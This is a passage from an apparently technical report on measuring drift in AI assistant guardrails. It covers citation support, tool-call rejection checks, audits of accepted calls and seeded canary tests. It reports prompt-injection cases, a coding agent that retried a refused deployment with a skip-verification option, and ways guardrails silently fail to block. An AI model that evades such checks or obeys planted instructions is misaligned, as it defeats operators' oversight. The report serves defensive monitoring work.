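| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The same answers from claude-opus-5 score 98, 85 or 37 per cent depending on the measure. In the last column, a judge looked for missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had received and usually found it, so most of this model's unsupported details were in its sources, but its quotes were too short to include them. It also wrote longer sentences than gpt-5.4, which gives each quote more to support, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length. The main judge agreed well with two human annotators, both of whom co-wrote the paper. The questions were easier than real ones because the researchers wrote them from material in the guidelines.

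Measurements on real conversations are rarer. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same companies. They split the answers that used web search into claims and used an automated judge to check each claim against the pages. The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the platform and setting. Some other claims were supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer. Another 14 to 53 per cent of claims on three of the platforms were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited, and at least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in any page. People agreed with the automated judge on 93 per cent of a sample.

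Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, also often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of cited links worked and over 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for two models, support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent throughout, so a monitor that checked only those two would have missed the decline.

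*OpenBioRQ* (2026) also shows that a citation can exist without supporting its claim. Agents answering open biomedical questions produced 4,649 citations with genuine identifiers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of these and partly supported it in 46.7 per cent. The remaining 15.9 per cent cited the wrong paper, though a second judge put that share at 10.6 per cent.

Other results look much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracies of 78 to 94 per cent from DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions that Onweller and colleagues also drew on. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found 40 to 80 per cent in public search engines and research agents, using a judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). These studies differ in their models, judges and rules for matching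 citations, so none provides a target for operators. Operators can more usefully compare their results with their own earlier ones from the same method.

A low supported-coverage score can have more than one cause. Hirsch and colleagues measured supported coverage of 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent in three open-source research systems, using 20 questions for each. In the lowest-scoring system, 95 per cent of the errors were claims that its inputs did not support, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. In the system that scored 28.5 per cent, nearly 90 per cent of the errors were citation errors, and some citations pointed to its internal notes instead of documents.

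### How prompt edits change citations

An experiment in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) parallels the invented edit that raised coverage to 100 per cent. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 open models without retrieval and changed only the prompt. Among models trained to follow instructions, an estimated 34 per cent of answers contained at least one fabricated or misused citation when the question was asked plainly, compared with 74 per cent when the prompt asked for at least two citations. When the prompt asked for a longer answer and didn't mention sources, the rate was 28 percentage points lower than when it asked for citations, so length alone does not explain the increase.

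A model that picks from 20 numbered passages has less opportunity to invent a source, so these rates do not carry over to retrieval systems. The corresponding error in those systems is citing a real passage that does not support the claim. In Naboulsi's test, allowing models to admit uncertainty cut the share of answers with any citation from 68 to 32 per cent across all 12 models. An operator who tracked coverage would have recorded that as a serious decline.

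Better prompt wording can improve citation coverage and support. Hirsch and colleagues added one instruction to a research system's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Supported coverage rose from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent over 50 questions, and citation precision from 87.6 to 91.0 per cent. The standard errors were 2 to 4 points, so chance could explain part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues told models that their quotes must support every point of a claim, support improved for most models but coverage hardly changed, so coverage alone can miss improvements in support as well as declines.

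Prompt edits unrelated to citations can also affect them. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. Qwen 2.5 went from passing 26 of 30 retrieval tests to passing 9, while Llama 3 went from 19 to 22. The tests checked only for citation markers and expected words, and each ran once. Still, the drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, and the opposite result for Llama 3 means that a team cannot assume an edit is safe because it worked on another model.

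### Support and actual use

A source can support a claim even if the model never used that source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it. A model may instead generate a statement from its training, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then look for a passage to cite. They call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation looks the same to the reader as a faithful one.

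For a guardrail, the difference between the passage an answer cites and the passage that influenced it matters most when the influential passage is untrusted. If the assistant takes a delivery date from a planted web page but cites an internal page with the same date, the support check passes and the log records a trusted source. The operator has to change the prompt and run the model again to find out which passages influenced an answer.

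One way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove it and check whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) applied this test to a question about whether two film-makers had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two right documents. But when the ten retrieved documents were removed one at a time, removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect. This is a single example, and a model's wording can vary between runs even when its input stays the same.

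*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the changes after removing a news article with the differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, to allow for variation between runs. Across 1,303 removals, changes in a model's forecast were only weakly related to changes in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.215). The experiment was about reasoning, not citations, but the same comparison would make a citation test more reliable. A removal test can still miss passages the model used, because removing one may change nothing if another contains the same fact.

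The other test checks whether planted text can change which passage a model cites. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited for that claim, and ran it again with the original source still in the prompt. In one case, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker, but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon after they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to it. Citations moved in this way for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a set of web questions. Three search agents built on the same model, with extra training that rewarded correct answers, did no better overall.

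The researchers also checked how often the model would have cited the chosen passage with nothing planted in it. For passages the model had not cited, the rate was zero. In another version of the test, they planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of its new answers, compared with 100 per cent without the planted words, so the planted words did not raise the rate. Wallat and colleagues' earlier estimate, that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, came from a test without this control.

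The planting test shows that a model can choose citations by matching words. It doesn't prove which passage the model relied on in the first run, because the planted words are new evidence in the second. Removal tests address that question more directly but require more runs. For each of 50 sampled answers, the invented operator would need 20 removals and perhaps five repeats of the original prompt, or 1,250 runs in total. That is an eighth of a day's traffic, so it makes sense as a monthly check or after a change of model.

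### Citations by source class

An operator can also watch for untrusted material gaining influence by counting citations for each source class. The count should stand next to each class's share of the passages in the prompt, since a new ranker can change that share by itself. Suppose the invented assistant's passages keep the same mix while its citations change:

| Source class | Share of passages, both months | Share of citations, March | Share of citations, April |
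|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal | 70% | 80% | 68% |
| Email | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Web | 10% | 6% | 18% |

In April, the model cites web pages three times as often as in March, although it receives no more of them. The cause could be harmless, such as more questions about other companies. It could also be a new model that is more likely to cite text written in the style of web pages, or planted passages containing instructions to cite them. The operator can narrow this down by listing the claims supported only by a web page. Claims about bank accounts are more worrying than claims about trade fairs, even if there are far fewer of them.

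Published audits suggest that changing the model could cause a shift like this. *Assessing Web Search* (Vykopal, 2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about five misinformation-prone topics. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o more often cited non-credible ones on sensitive topics. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's AI-written search summaries cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from citations to pages outside the retrieved results. The invented assistant should have no such citations, so its operator should count them separately and investigate any that appear.

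Citation counts don't measure the influence of passages that the model uses without citing. Amani and colleagues' figure of 14 to 53 per cent suggests that such use can be common. In the sampled answers with full grids, the operator can count the claims that only an uncited passage supports, again by source class.

### Changes that are not drift

All these ratios can change while the assistant cites as well as before. Suppose the model in the contract example shortens its summaries by leaving out the two claims that had no citation. Coverage rises from 80 to 100 per cent and supported coverage from 60 to 75 per cent, but the number of supported claims is still six. Shortening can also lower the ratios if the model combines three facts in one sentence and cites a source for only two of them.

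Longer answers can contain a smaller share of supported claims. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes a research agent that added claims when it revised its reports, but the number of supported claims did not increase as much. The operator should therefore record the average numbers of claims, citations and supported claims per answer alongside the percentages.

Refusals change which answers the operator measures. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard, each answer makes 10 claims, and citations support 70 per cent of claims on easy questions and 20 per cent on hard ones. Supported coverage is 60 per cent overall. If the assistant begins to refuse the hard questions, supported coverage rises to 70 per cent, even though the remaining answers have not changed. Users may or may not prefer this, but the operator can detect it only by tracking the refusal rate. That rate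 depends heavily on the model. Khan and Bhuyan gave four closely related models the same prompt and passages, and the models refused between 15 and 52 per cent of questions.

Citation rates also vary with the type of question. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found the lowest rates on yes/no questions, in every dataset and with every method tested. If the hypothetical assistant supports 40 per cent of claims on yes/no questions and 65 per cent on others, and the share of claims that answer yes/no questions grows from a fifth to half, supported coverage falls from 60 to 52.5 per cent. As with blocked retrievals, the operator can multiply each question type's current share of claims by its baseline rate and add the results to get the expected coverage. Here that is also 52.5 per cent, so the new mix of questions accounts for the whole drop.

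## Measuring rejected tool payloads

A badly supported claim may mislead the employee who reads it, but a tool call changes something as soon as it runs. When the hypothetical assistant tries to open a ticket about late pump seals, the payload goes through several checks before reaching the ticket system. Each check rejects payloads for a different reason, so a single count of rejections mixes formatting errors with attempts to break policy.

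### Five checks and their denominators

A validator first checks the payload's structure against the tool's schema, confirming that the tool exists and that each required field is present and has the right type. The values check then tests whether the urgency is on the permitted list and the supplier number is real. The permission check determines whether this employee may use this tool on this record. The policy check applies rules about content and circumstances, such as a ban on sending contracts to outside addresses. Finally, a person approves or refuses any call that can't be undone.

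A call that fails one check never reaches the next, so each check needs its own denominator:

$$\text{rejection rate at a check} = \frac{n_{\text{rejected there}}}{n_{\text{reached it}}}$$

On an ordinary day, the invented assistant makes 2,000 calls, of which 60 fail:

| Check | Calls that reached it | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structure | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| Allowed values | 1,960 | 0 | 0% |
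| Permission | 1,960 | 5 | 0.26% |
| Policy | 1,955 | 15 | 0.77% |
| Human approval | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Both zeros are ambiguous. The values check may have found nothing wrong, or it may not be working. The person who approved all 100 calls may have read each one carefully or may have stopped reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to suspect the latter. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to run a single action. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated system, and the testers may have been less careful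 than usual because they were not working on their own code. Still, operators should record how many requests an approver has already seen that day.

Some checks ask the user a question instead of deciding. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts this outcome as a miss when the action was forbidden and as a false positive when it was harmless. In live traffic, nobody has yet labelled the action forbidden or harmless, so the operator should report these questions as a separate outcome.

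Rejection labels also need care. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested a system that checks every tool call against formal rules. In simulated customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, the system blocked 1,702 calls, but the counts by cause add up to 2,076 because one call can break several rules. A system that stops checking at the first failure would record only one cause per call. Of the 551 calls labeled invalid invocations, 534 were to tools the agent had no permission to use, mostly ones meant for the customer's own phone. Only 17 had malformed arguments, although the label suggests bad formatting.

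### When the total stays at 60

Suppose the team edits the assistant's prompt. There are still 60 rejections a day, but structural rejections rise from 40 to 52, policy rejections fall from 15 to 5, and permission rejections fall from 5 to 3. The policy rejection rate is now 5 in 1,945, or 0.26 per cent, a third of what it was. If this continued for two weeks, chance would not plausibly explain it.

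The innocent reading is that the new prompt explains the rules better, so the model proposes fewer forbidden calls. The worrying one is that the model proposes as many as before and the policy check misses most of them. For example, the model may now put an outside address in the free-text message field, while the rule reads only the recipient field. Assuming that every policy rejection is correct, the figures might be:

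| Invented assistant, per day | Before the edit | After, innocent | After, worrying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forbidden calls reaching the policy check | 17 | 6 | 17 |
| Rejected | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 88% | 83% | 29% |

The rejection log is identical in the last two columns.

Another possible explanation is that the model is proposing the same forbidden calls in a broken format, so they fail before reaching the policy check. This would account for structural rejections rising by 12 while rejections at the later checks fell by 12. The malformed calls do no harm, but the policy rejections would return once someone fixed the formatting. The operator can test this by running the permission and policy checks on the malformed payloads that are still readable, without executing them.

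A prompt edit can also reduce structural rejections by causing the agent to replace missing values with wrong ones. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an automated editor that told an agent to write its "best estimate" when unsure of a value instead of leaving it empty. The agent's test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and 12 of the 13 new failures were in cells that should have been blank. In the invented assistant, such an instruction could replace a missing supplier number with a plausible one. The payload would then pass the structural check, and would also pass the values check if the number belonged to a real supplier.

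### Retries and repairs

Many applications return a rejected call to the model and let it try again. Suppose the 2,000 daily calls are all first attempts, the model gets up to two retries for each malformed payload, and half of the retries succeed. The validator rejects 40 first attempts, 20 first retries and 10 second retries. The structural rejection rate is 2 per cent of first attempts and 3.4 per cent of all 2,060 attempts. If the log keeps only the last attempt for each action, the rate is 0.5 per cent. The first-attempt rate is the best to track, because a change in the retry limit doesn't affect it.

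The wording of a refusal can also change the count. When LeanGuard's refusals included only the fact that a call had not run, the models made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. When the refusals also included the broken rule and a hint, the models made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions. An operator who counted blocked calls would see a 27 per cent drop after improving the error message, even though the policy had not changed.

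Retries also affect the denominator of the rejection rate. In *AgentLTL* (2026), models repeated a call after a warning at most about 4 per cent of the time for any type of rule. But warnings still added about 6 tool calls per run for one model and 10 for another, because the models tried to correct their mistakes. If most of these extra calls pass, the rejection rate falls even though the number of rejections does not.

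One wrong refusal can also cause many others. In a set of medical tasks, LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients. Most later calls failed because the patient did not exist, and the log recorded these as conflicts with the current state of the database. In total, LeanGuard stopped 36,511 calls in harmless medical tasks. The operator should therefore group rejections by request and look at the earliest in each group.

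A model's behavior after a refusal matters for safety because the model may try to bypass the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check. The agent then retried with an option that skips verification. Anthropic's system now stops the agent and involves a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. For each refused action, the operator should record whether a changed version later ran, and review a sample of those versions to distinguish acceptable corrections, such as a fixed date, from workarounds, such as a different route to the same outside address.

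Some applications repair malformed payloads before validating them, such as by adding a missing bracket or turning the text "5" into a number. If they do this silently, the structural rejection rate can stay near zero while the model's output gets steadily worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) stores the raw output alongside the parsed result, which would make these errors visible. The operator can then count repaired payloads separately and add them to the rejected ones to calculate the share that arrived malformed.

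Repairs can also be wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested automatic repair on a related problem, faulty results from software services. On 216 counting tasks with faults that the method was not designed for, it gave 79 correct answers, 102 wrong answers and 35 answers of "unknown". A more cautious rule, which gave no answer when its check found a problem, reduced wrong answers to 53 but also reduced correct answers to 41.

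Sankar and colleagues tried a stricter kind of repair on recorded refusals. Their software looked for a small edit to each call that it could prove the policy allowed. It succeeded for 88 of 252 refusals caused by argument values, mostly by changing the refund destination to the original payment method. The proof doesn't show that the customer wants the refund sent there, so the user should confirm any repair that changes a value.

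### Schemas, tool names and strict output

A looser schema reduces rejections immediately. If a developer makes the supplier number optional, payloads without one stop failing, and the ticket system must handle them. If the urgency field changes from a fixed list to free text, the values check no longer rejects any text in that field.

Tool definitions change often enough for this to be a practical problem. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) catalogues fixes to servers that connect models to tools through a common protocol, including 15 corrections to a tool's declared inputs and 5 to tool names. After a tool is renamed, calls that use the old name fail the structural check, which is easy to notice. But the policy may also still use the old name, and then no rule applies to the new one. Suppose 10 of the invented assistant's 15 daily policy rejections are for its email tool,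 and a release renames that tool without updating the policy. If calls that match no rule are allowed, policy rejections fall to 5 a day, as they did after the prompt edit.

A new tool with no policy has the same effect. LeanGuard refuses any call that no rule permits, and in security tests it stopped 5,792 calls whose effects it could not determine, almost half of them general shell commands. A system that allows unmatched calls would have run them all and counted them as policy passes. The log should therefore record "no policy found" as a separate outcome, and the policy rejection rate should be calculated only over calls to which at least one rule applied.

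Strict output modes prevent most structural errors. As *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, the model's supplier turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, stops the model from choosing a token that would break it. Without this mode, trailing commas and cut-off output accounted for 39 per cent of the errors in its tests. However, suppliers support only some features of the schema language, so a team may have to simplify its schema, which can remove limits on values.

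A tool call can have a valid format and still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested strict output on a standard set of function-calling tasks and found a 0.0 percentage point improvement in correctness for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) therefore scores structure and content separately. It also warns against comparing values too literally. When the comparison ignored differences such as a missing full stop in a company name, 10 apparent errors disappeared and 13 real ones remained.

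If the hypothetical operator turned on strict output, its 40 structural rejections could fall to zero, reducing the total from 60 to about 20. A chart of the total would show an apparent improvement of two-thirds, although the assistant would still propose as many forbidden calls as before.

### Implicit formats and changing judges

The most direct evidence on prompt edits and structural failures comes from Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a small study at an ICLR 2026 workshop on monitoring models under drift. Zhu examined edits that change a prompt's wording, order or emphasis but not its task. The models had to answer in three sections, a format that some prompts stated explicitly and others left implicit. Three language models acted as judges, each scoring answers from the other two suppliers' models, which gave six combinations of judge and model with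 eight verdicts each.

The judges found that 8 of 48 answers broke the required structure with the explicit format, compared with 34 of 48 with the implicit format. The mean total score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10, and failures increased on all five qualities scored. Results did not worsen steadily as the prompts became less explicit, and some variants kept the structure better than the baseline prompt did.

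Zhu then changed the judge's prompt and had the judge score the same saved answers again. This comparison was available for only one combination, in which ChatGPT judged eight Gemini answers to the implicit prompts. ChatGPT reported a broken structure in all eight answers with the first version of the judge prompt and in none with the two later versions. The mean score rose from 0 to 8 and then to 10.

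This second result weakens the first. The 34 failures came from a baseline judge, which was probably the first version of the prompt. If so, later versions did not find 8 of them. The samples are also very small. Two judges scored each supplier's answers, so the 48 verdicts may cover only 24 different answers. The judge comparison covers 8 answers from one model. The study shows that a prompt edit or a new judge can greatly change the measured failure rate, but its samples are too small to estimate reliably how often this happens. It also tested sections of text, whereas a tool payload has a schema that ordinary software can check. Operators should use a validator to check structure and keep language-model judges for questions of meaning.

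Many policy checks rely on such a judge, as do audits. Zhu recommends fixing the judge's version and never combining results from different versions. Even this may not be enough. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reran two judge models with the same prompts on a newer version of the serving software. One gave the same verdict in 392 of 400 cases, and the other in only 289. With hosted models, the supplier may also replace the judge without notice, so *MOSS* (2026), a production monitoring system, records the judge's identity on every run.

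The model that writes the payloads can change in the same way. *ContractBench* (2026) found that compliance with required formats and values fell and later recovered across updates of the GPT-5 family. GPT-5.1's failures were concentrated on tasks that required preserving data exactly. An update from the model's vendor could therefore cause a jump in rejections for an assistant that copies supplier numbers into payloads, even with no change to the prompt.

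### Harmless calls that a policy check rejects

A policy rejection may be a mistake. The false-rejection rate is the false-positive rate for calls that reach a check. As with blocked passages, calculating it requires labels as well as the log. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) make this point in *POLAR* about their own record of 1,745 blocked decisions. The rate excludes malformed payloads from harmless requests. *AgentGuardian* (2026) similarly counts failures caused by the model's own errors separately from wrong refusals by the access policy.

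Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test in which every forbidden call uses a permitted tool, so a check has to examine the arguments and circumstances. A transfer tool might be allowed, for example, but only for amounts up to $500. They gave the same proposed calls to several language models acting as policy checks:

| Policy check | Harmless episodes with a blocked call | Forbidden episodes in which a violating call ran |
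|---|---:|---:|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 2.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 3.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| Phi-4 | 28.4% | 15.0% |

The prompted version of Qwen3-14B flagged 96.7 per cent of violating calls, but it often chose a response milder than blocking, so many of those calls still ran. An operator who counted every flag as a rejection would greatly overestimate how many violating calls the check stopped.

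Checks written in code can wrongly refuse fewer calls than checks made by a language model. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences against simulated users who tried to talk a shop assistant into forbidden actions. Coded rules reduced the rate of failure under attack by 8.4 percentage points on average, and a language model that read the whole conversation reduced it by 9.4. But the coded rules blocked a call in 2.6 per cent of 1,242 harmless episodes, compared with 24.7 per cent for the language model. Of the authorized calls that the language model held up, 175 later went through and 147 never did. The operator should count delayed calls separately from those that never go through, since a brief delay harms the user much less than a task that never gets done.

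As with sanitization errors, false rejections affect a larger share of tasks than of calls. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a checker flagged 26.5 per cent of harmless calls but 40.8 per cent of harmless tasks. A second review cleared 23 of the 73 flagged calls and reduced the share of harmless tasks blocked from 32.9 to 26.3 per cent.

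Anthropic reports a much lower rate for Claude Code's automated check. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But the second stage raised the miss rate on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized from 6.6 to 17 per cent. There were only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Even a false-rejection rate of 0.4 per cent would produce about 8 wrong refusals a day in the invented assistant, about half of its 15 policy rejections.

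### Auditing accepted calls

To find out why policy rejections fell from 15 to 5, the operator has to examine the calls the assistant was allowed to make. The operator can audit a sample of these calls and measure the share that should have been refused.

The invented assistant still executes 1,940 calls a day, of which about 1 is forbidden in the innocent case and 12 in the worrying case. Reviewers who check 200 randomly chosen calls a day should find about 9 forbidden ones a week in the worrying case, and usually one or none in the innocent case. They can save work by concentrating on calls that could do serious damage. If 300 calls a day send something outside the company, and all the forbidden calls are among these, reviewing 31 of the 300 each day would find just as many.

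Software can recheck every accepted call if the rules are deterministic and the log keeps the facts they depend on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* reports identical decisions when its checker ran on 2,975 calls, once after the fact and once as if before each execution. A recheck finds calls that bypassed the guardrail, or that ran because a framework change had disconnected the block. It can't find errors in the rules themselves. LeanGuard had no executed violations when Sankar and colleagues replayed its calls through its own rules, and they point out that this result was guaranteed by construction.

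A separate judge can look for calls that should have been blocked but passed the policy check, but people have to verify its findings. Sankar and colleagues used one to review completed tasks and examined 88 flagged tasks in which LeanGuard had accepted every call. Some exposed real gaps, such as limits on mobile data that nobody had written into the formal policy. In others, the software had recorded the customer's consent incorrectly. But the judge also flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming that were allowed because the customer was abroad, which it had missed. Reviewers therefore need the same records that the policy check used, as they stood when the call ran.

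Reviewers should mainly ask whether the user authorized the particular action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. In a later review of flagged sessions, Anthropic gave each action one score for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user had requested it. The invented operator could use the same two scores to decide which accepted calls to investigate first. An unrequested email containing a contract would come before an unnecessary ticket, even if there were many more such tickets.

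## Testing known cases before and after each change

In a seeded test, the operator inserts an item whose correct treatment is already known, such as a passage with a planted instruction, and checks whether the control responds correctly. This doesn't depend on real attacks, whereas an audit of accepted calls finds a weakened control only after real forbidden calls have got through, and on most days few do.

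Testing known cases reveals a decline in the filter much more clearly than live counts do. When the hypothetical assistant received 20 harmful passages a day, a fall in the filter's catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent lowered the daily block count by only six. If the operator runs 100 known attacks through the same filter, the number caught falls from about 90 to about 60.

The operator also needs known harmless items, because a filter that blocks everything catches every attack.

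### Choosing and inserting test items

Each source class needs its own test items because attacks arrive differently in each. For email, the invented operator might use a fake notice of a changed bank account and a request to forward a contract. Web items would include white text on a white background, and internal items would include a salary file the test user is not allowed to open. The best harmless items resemble these attacks: a supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account, a security training page that quotes an attack, or the sentence "Do not ship before payment clears."

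Suppose the operator keeps 300 harmful and 1,000 harmless items for each of the three classes, or 3,900 in all. Running the whole set adds about 2 per cent to a day's filtering. The harmless sets are larger because wrong blocks are rare. If the false-positive rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected number of wrong blocks rises from 10 to 20 in a set of 1,000, but only from 1 to 2 in a set of 100.

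Most tests can run in a separate copy of the system. A copy may have different settings or routes, however, so some items have to go through the live system, with precautions:

- Only a test account can open the seeded documents, so they don't appear in employees' answers.
- The planted instruction is harmless even if every control fails. It might ask the model to add a nonsense word to its answer, or to email an address that the operator owns.
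- Tool calls go through all the real checks, but a stand-in then records the payload instead of executing it.
- The log identifies the item as a test, but the text contains nothing that would let a guardrail recognize it as one.

The operator also has to leave the seeded tests out of the live counts. With 60 seeded attacks a day and 20 real ones, the tests would otherwise make up three quarters of the attacks counted. The test account's requests may also take a different path from ordinary requests, for instance because an administrator once exempted the account from a slow check. The release and route in its records should match those of ordinary requests.

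Teams should run the full test set before a change goes live and again just after. They should also run a smaller set every day, because suppliers can change hosted models without notice. Commey recommends using fixed model versions where suppliers offer them and running the tests even after minor updates.

Daily tests should be spread over the day, since some faults affect only part of the traffic. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an incident at Anthropic in which routing errors affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the customer interface. If a similar fault disabled a hosted guardrail for 16 per cent of requests, a single test would probably miss it. Twenty tests at different times would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one affected request.

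### Checking what the control saw and did

A test that looks only at the final answer can pass for the wrong reason. If the passage filter never reads a planted instruction but the main model happens to ignore it, the answer looks fine. The operator should therefore check each control's own records as well as the outcome:

| Control received the harmful item | Control flagged it | System stopped it | Likely explanation |
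|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The control works for this item |
| Yes | Yes | No | The flag does not lead to a block |
| Yes | No | No | The detector missed the item |
| No | – | No | The item took another route, or was in a field the control does not read |
| No | – | Yes | Another control stopped it, and this one remains untested |

Liao turned this distinction into a test format called a canary contract. A canary is a small, easily recognized test item, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a fake password. The contract specifies two software versions to compare, the safety boundary that should apply in both, and exactly where to place the canary. The test then checks whether the canary reached the guardrail and, where the guardrail controls an action, whether the right action followed.

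Where the canary is placed matters most. Suppose an update to the invented assistant's framework moves email attachments into a new field. The canary should appear only in that field. If it also appeared in the email body, the filter would catch it there and the test would pass even if the filter had stopped scanning attachments.

The NeMo Guardrails case shows why the contract needs both checks. A detector that searched for forbidden patterns found the canary and returned a structured result with a field marking the match, but the framework let the text through because nothing translated that result into a decision to block. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* documents a default rule that would explain this. When a guardrail did not specify how to interpret its result, the framework treated "true" as allowed, blocked numbers below 0.5, and allowed anything that was neither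 a true-or-false value nor a number, including any structured result. The repaired version added the missing translation and blocked the same canary.

NVIDIA has since removed the rule. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, its built-in guardrails must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list two other fixes in the same version, 0.24.0. The framework had treated some unreadable responses from content-safety models as successful checks, and one of its services had reported a pass when the requested checks could not run. An operator can test for such faults by sending the framework a garbled guardrail response and checking that it does not record a pass.

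A documented limit of NVIDIA's framework is that guardrails cannot rewrite streamed output, which users see as the model generates it. If an operator turns on streaming to make the assistant feel faster, a guardrail that masks account numbers could stop working even though guardrails that block whole answers still work. Operators should therefore test the same seeded answer with streaming on and off.

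### Four kinds of monitor-validity failure

Liao uses the term "monitor-validity failure" for a case in which the application keeps running but safety evidence never reaches the decision that depends on it. The 18 confirmed cases come from 11 groups of software projects, written in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. Liao sorted them by the first connection that broke:

| Family | Cases | What goes wrong | Where the canary belongs |
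|---|---:|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The relevant content or its metadata is no longer attached to the object the guardrail reads | Only in the new location |
| Adapter | 5 | A positive detection does not lead to an action | Where the detector is certain to find it |
| Authority | 4 | Several fields describe the same event, and the guardrail trusts the wrong one | In the field that should count, with harmless content in the other |
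| Surface | 4 | The framework adds a new kind of input or output, or creates it after the check has run | Only in the new kind of input or output |

In one carrier failure, a policy analyser detected a forbidden tool call nested inside a message but discarded the violation because the framework had marked only the outer message as awaiting a decision. An authority failure can occur when a guardrail reads only the harmless-looking text of a message and misses a tool call in the structured metadata. Images and streamed responses often cause surface failures because many guardrails were built for complete text messages.

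Fourteen of the 18 failures reached enforcement, meaning they affected whether the software would block, rewrite or interrupt something. In seven of these 14, Liao observed the framework's own action. Another six involved a configured enforcement point, and one used a simulated component to show the consequence. The four failures that did not reach enforcement affected the evidence given to a verifier, a safety prompt or a log.

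Ordinary functional tests would have missed many of these failures. Liao compared several kinds of test on five representative cases, and the functional tests passed on the broken version in all five. In the NeMo case and one other, even a test of whether the detector saw the canary would have passed, because the failure occurred after that step.

These counts do not show how common the problem is. Liao searched a pool of 195 references and other sources for public repairs that seemed relevant, and kept those that could be reproduced reliably. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed cases, and a later search of 300 recent proposed changes confirmed one more. These results do not measure prevalence either, because a search of repairs misses failures that nobody has noticed.

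None of the 18 cases shows the full course from working to failing, either. In nine, the guardrail was already supposed to cover the affected path. Eight involved a newly supported kind of input or output that the guardrail had never covered, and Liao classed the remaining case separately. If an operator runs the same canary at every release, the dated results will supply the missing evidence by showing the last version that passed and the first that failed.

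### Harmless context and flip rate

A control can receive the test item and still judge it differently because of the surrounding text. She and colleagues measure this with the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{\text{flipped}}}{n}$$

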